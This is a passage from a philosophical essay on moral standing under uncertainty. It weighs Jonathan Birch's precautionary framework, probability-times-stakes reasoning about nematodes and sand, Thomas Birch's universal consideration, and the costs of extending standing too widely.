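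The philosopher Farhan Lakhany objects that Jonathan Birch's framework is less neutral than it looks. Birch accepts that a reasonable person could believe that all living things are conscious, but he excludes plants because they lack a kind of evidence that would be irrelevant if that belief were true. By requiring this evidence, he takes a side against that belief, but if he dropped the requirement, every living thing would be a candidate for consciousness and the framework would give no guidance.

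Jonathan Birch answers that a person can believe that all life is conscious and still admit that the belief is too speculative to base law on. Courts already reason like this about brain death. Doctors may remove organs from a registered donor whose brain has died, although some of her tissues are still alive, and no court would stop them on the grounds that living tissue might be conscious. I think this is a sound defence of the framework as public policy, though Lakhany is right that it is not neutral.

 

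All this concerns only empirical uncertainty. Jonathan Birch regards biocentrism as a reasonable view and offers the duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering as a minimum that people with different ethical views can share. A biocentrist could accept this duty and propose a similar rule for living things. Precautions would be easy to design, because foresters know what damages an oak. Someone who wanted a rule for beings that meet an unknown criterion could not begin to design precautions, because she would not know what evidence to collect or what harm to prevent.

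#### Weighing probability by stakes

A threshold policy treats a being with a 1% chance of moral standing the same as one with a 90% chance if both pass the threshold. Another policy is to multiply the chance that a being has standing by how much is at stake for it. If a shrimp has a 50% chance, its interests get half the weight they would get if it certainly had standing. An oak with a 10% chance gets a tenth of the full weight, and even the full weight would be very small if VanDeVeer is right that a merely living thing has almost no value.

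We do not know how likely the thermostat is to have moral standing, how much would be at stake if it did, or whether switching it off would be good or bad for it. If we have no more reason to expect harm than benefit, the two possibilities roughly cancel out and the thermostat makes no difference to the decision. This is a better reason to ignore it than claiming to be certain that it has no standing.

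### Many unlikely candidates

Multiplying probabilities by stakes can produce strange results when there are enormous numbers of unlikely candidates. Nematodes are tiny worms, many of which live in soil and have only a few hundred neurons. Sebo thinks there is a low but real chance that they are sentient. Suppose we measure everything in hens, so that killing one hen counts as 1. The expected harm of destroying a group is then:

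expected harm = number of beings × chance that each has standing × harm to each if it does

The chances and weights below are invented, and the numbers of worms and grains are only rough.

| Group | Number | Chance of standing | Harm to each, in hens | Expected harm, in hens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small flock of hens | 50 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Nematodes in a hectare of soil | 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 100 |
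| Grains of sand on a large beach | 10 quadrillion | 1 in 10 billion | 0.001 | 1,000 |

On these figures, a farmer who kills the worms in one hectare does twice as much expected harm as one who kills the whole flock. A company that melted the beach into glass would do twenty times as much.

One reply is that these probabilities are far too high. According to *Plant Sentience and the Precautionary Principle*, robots and software can already learn, remember and communicate, so finding these abilities in plants raises the chance that plants feel at most infinitesimally. The same reasoning could apply to worms. But lowering the probabilities solves the problem only if they fall faster than the numbers rise, which may not happen with things as numerous as grains of sand.

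A threshold would exclude both the nematodes and the sand. People usually object to ignoring tiny risks because they add up. One car journey is very unlikely to kill anyone, but a government that ignored the risk of every journey would ignore thousands of deaths. This objection does not apply to nematodes in the same way. They are so similar that either nearly all of them have standing or nearly none do, so having more of them raises the stakes without making it more likely that they matter.

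The objection does apply across different *kinds* of being. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, each with an independent one in 2,000 chance of having standing. Under Sebo and Long's threshold, we could ignore every one of them, yet the chance that at least one has standing is about 39%. That is a reason to keep investigating unlikely candidates, even if we can reasonably ignore each of them in everyday decisions.

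Sebo and Long also think people's moral obligations are limited. People may look after themselves, and they need projects they can keep up. So, on their view, the farmer doesn't have to give up farming for the sake of worms. But these limits don't protect the hens if the choice is between sparing them and sparing the worms.

Jonathan Birch protects the hens more directly by giving sentient beings lexical priority. He argues that even the smallest interest of one sentient being can outweigh the gravest interests of any number of non-sentient microorganisms. On this view, a vet treating a dog's infection would be wrong even to consider how many bacteria the antibiotics would kill. He makes a similar point about robot vacuum cleaners, assuming that they feel nothing. Without this priority, the frustrated interests of enough vacuum cleaners would outweigh an animal's agony.

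This works if the doubt is about whether a non-sentient being could have standing, but not if the bacteria might be sentient, because then they might have the same priority as the dog. Jonathan Birch's demand for positive evidence is more useful in that case. It excludes the sand, since the table's figure of one in ten billion is not an estimate of anything. Nematodes are harder, because they have nervous systems and move away from things that damage them. Birch counts them as investigation priorities, which seems about right.

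### Thomas Birch's universal consideration

In 1993 the environmental philosopher Thomas Birch argued that philosophers should stop looking for a criterion of moral considerability and give consideration to everything. By this he meant paying attention to things of all sorts to find out what, if anything, we owe them, rather than deciding in advance which beings deserve attention.

Goodpaster had used "consideration" for something a being deserves if it matters morally, but Thomas Birch used it for the earlier step of examining a being to find out what, if anything, we owe it. A nurse in an emergency department looks at everyone who comes in, including people who turn out to have nothing wrong with them, and looking at a patient does not commit her to treating him. Similarly, a person can consider a thermostat and conclude that she owes it nothing. Universal consideration therefore does not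 imply that everything has standing or that anyone must protect everything.

Thomas Birch defended his proposal by arguing that the search for a criterion assumes people are entitled to dominate whatever fails it. This criticism is unfair to some criteria, since philosophers have used sentience mainly to argue against how people treat animals. Birch also thought that the history of the question of what has moral standing shows that it should stay open, and that we often feel an obligation when we encounter something, before we apply any criterion.

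His best reason is that philosophers already have to consider things to test a criterion. Nobody can reasonably decide that oaks fall outside morality without first finding out what oaks are like. But this is a requirement of careful thinking, and it does not show that anyone owes the oak attention. Similarly, a detective should consider every suspect but may not owe it to each of them to do so.

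Attention is also limited, and a person who tried to attend to every grain of sand would have no time for her children. Universal consideration therefore has to mean something like being willing to look when there is a reason to, and then we need to know what counts as a reason. Attention also may not reveal much, since someone can study an oak for a week without learning whether its life matters.

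One way to develop the proposal is to treat consideration as an invitation that gives a thing the chance to respond in ways it otherwise could not. A hen in a bare cage cannot show how much she wants to bathe in dust, so a farmer who sees her only there may conclude that she has few needs. He will learn more if he lets her outside. This is good advice about hens, but it would teach us little about a thermostat, which only switches the boiler on or off, whatever chances we give it.

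Universal consideration therefore gives some guidance about how to inquire, since it rules out dismissing a being before anyone has looked at it, but very little about what to do afterwards. For example, if a road could go through either an oak wood or a field, we could consider both and still not know where to build it.

### What it costs to include too much

Sebo thinks that treating someone as an object is worse than treating an object as someone. That is plausible when the two mistakes are otherwise alike, but granting moral standing too widely can also do serious harm. In Nature's *Can AI feel distress?*, a reviewer of Jonathan Birch's book warns that we will needlessly restrict people's freedoms if we conclude too quickly that lobsters, fetuses or AI systems can suffer.

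If courts protected any living tissue that might conceivably be conscious, surgeons could not use organs from brain-dead donors, and patients who needed transplants would die. A law that protected every being that might have moral standing could also cover human embryos from conception and restrict women's choices about their pregnancies. Jonathan Birch avoids that conclusion by arguing that the ethics of abortion depends mainly on personhood and bodily autonomy, so a fetus's possible sentience does not settle it.

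Giving weight to beings that meet no accepted criterion would also put them in competition with beings whose standing is clear. Money spent on sparing nematodes can't be spent on hens, and a vet who worried about harming bacteria might leave a dog in pain. Chandaria and colleagues describe similar risks from mistakenly giving AI systems rights. People might divert resources from humans and animals, and might forbid the monitoring and deceptive tests that help keep AI systems safe.

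We should still be suspicious when the people who would bear a burden are the ones who estimate it. In 2010 the European Union extended its rules on animal research to cephalopods. Its expert panel had also recommended including decapods, but representatives of the bioscience sector objected that this would create too much paperwork, and the EU left them out. As Jonathan Birch says, the paperwork was a reason to make the procedures more efficient for every protected animal.

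McClelland notes that the precautionary principle requires only fairly cheap measures, so little is wasted if a being turns out not to be sentient. But a sentient being may deserve much more. Stunning a prawn costs little, for example, but if prawns can suffer, they may also have a claim not to be caught at all.

### When nobody knows what is good for a being

To benefit a being on purpose, a person needs some idea of what is good for it. People can sometimes learn this before they know whether the being has moral standing. McClelland gives the example of sharks, which probably cannot see colour because their eyes lack the necessary cells. Biologists can therefore conclude that sharks have no experience of colour without first deciding whether sharks are conscious. He suggests asking, in a similar way, whether AI systems have any states that would feel good or bad *if* they were conscious.

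If a shrimp is sentient, the things it avoids are probably bad for it, and we can find out what those are. Drought would be bad for an oak if biocentrists are right. But if a thermostat had standing because of some unknown property, we would have no idea whether to keep it running, leave it alone or take it apart.

When a being meets no accepted criterion for moral standing, it seems sensible to avoid doing anything irreversible to it. Suppose miners break into a sealed cave and find a mineral structure that grows, changes and repairs itself in ways nobody understands. They do not know how to help it, but they can stop drilling and call scientists. If the structure turns out to have moral standing, people can then work out how to treat it, and if it does not, the miners have lost a few weeks. Waiting is not completely safe, because a being that is suffering might be better off destroyed,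 but people can still destroy it later.

A rule against irreversible destruction cannot apply to every individual thing, because even burning a log or melting a snowflake is irreversible. The rule is more practical for kinds of things, since scientists can keep studying a kind as long as some examples survive. If the destroyed examples had moral standing, preserving the others would not help them. It would only allow people to avoid repeating the mistake.

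The case for waiting is therefore strongest when a thing is rare, poorly understood and easy to leave alone. The structure in the cave meets all three conditions. An ordinary thermostat is neither rare nor poorly understood, and it is easy to leave alone only while it works. A householder who replaces a broken one need not be certain that it has no standing, because nobody can tell her what she should do differently if it does.
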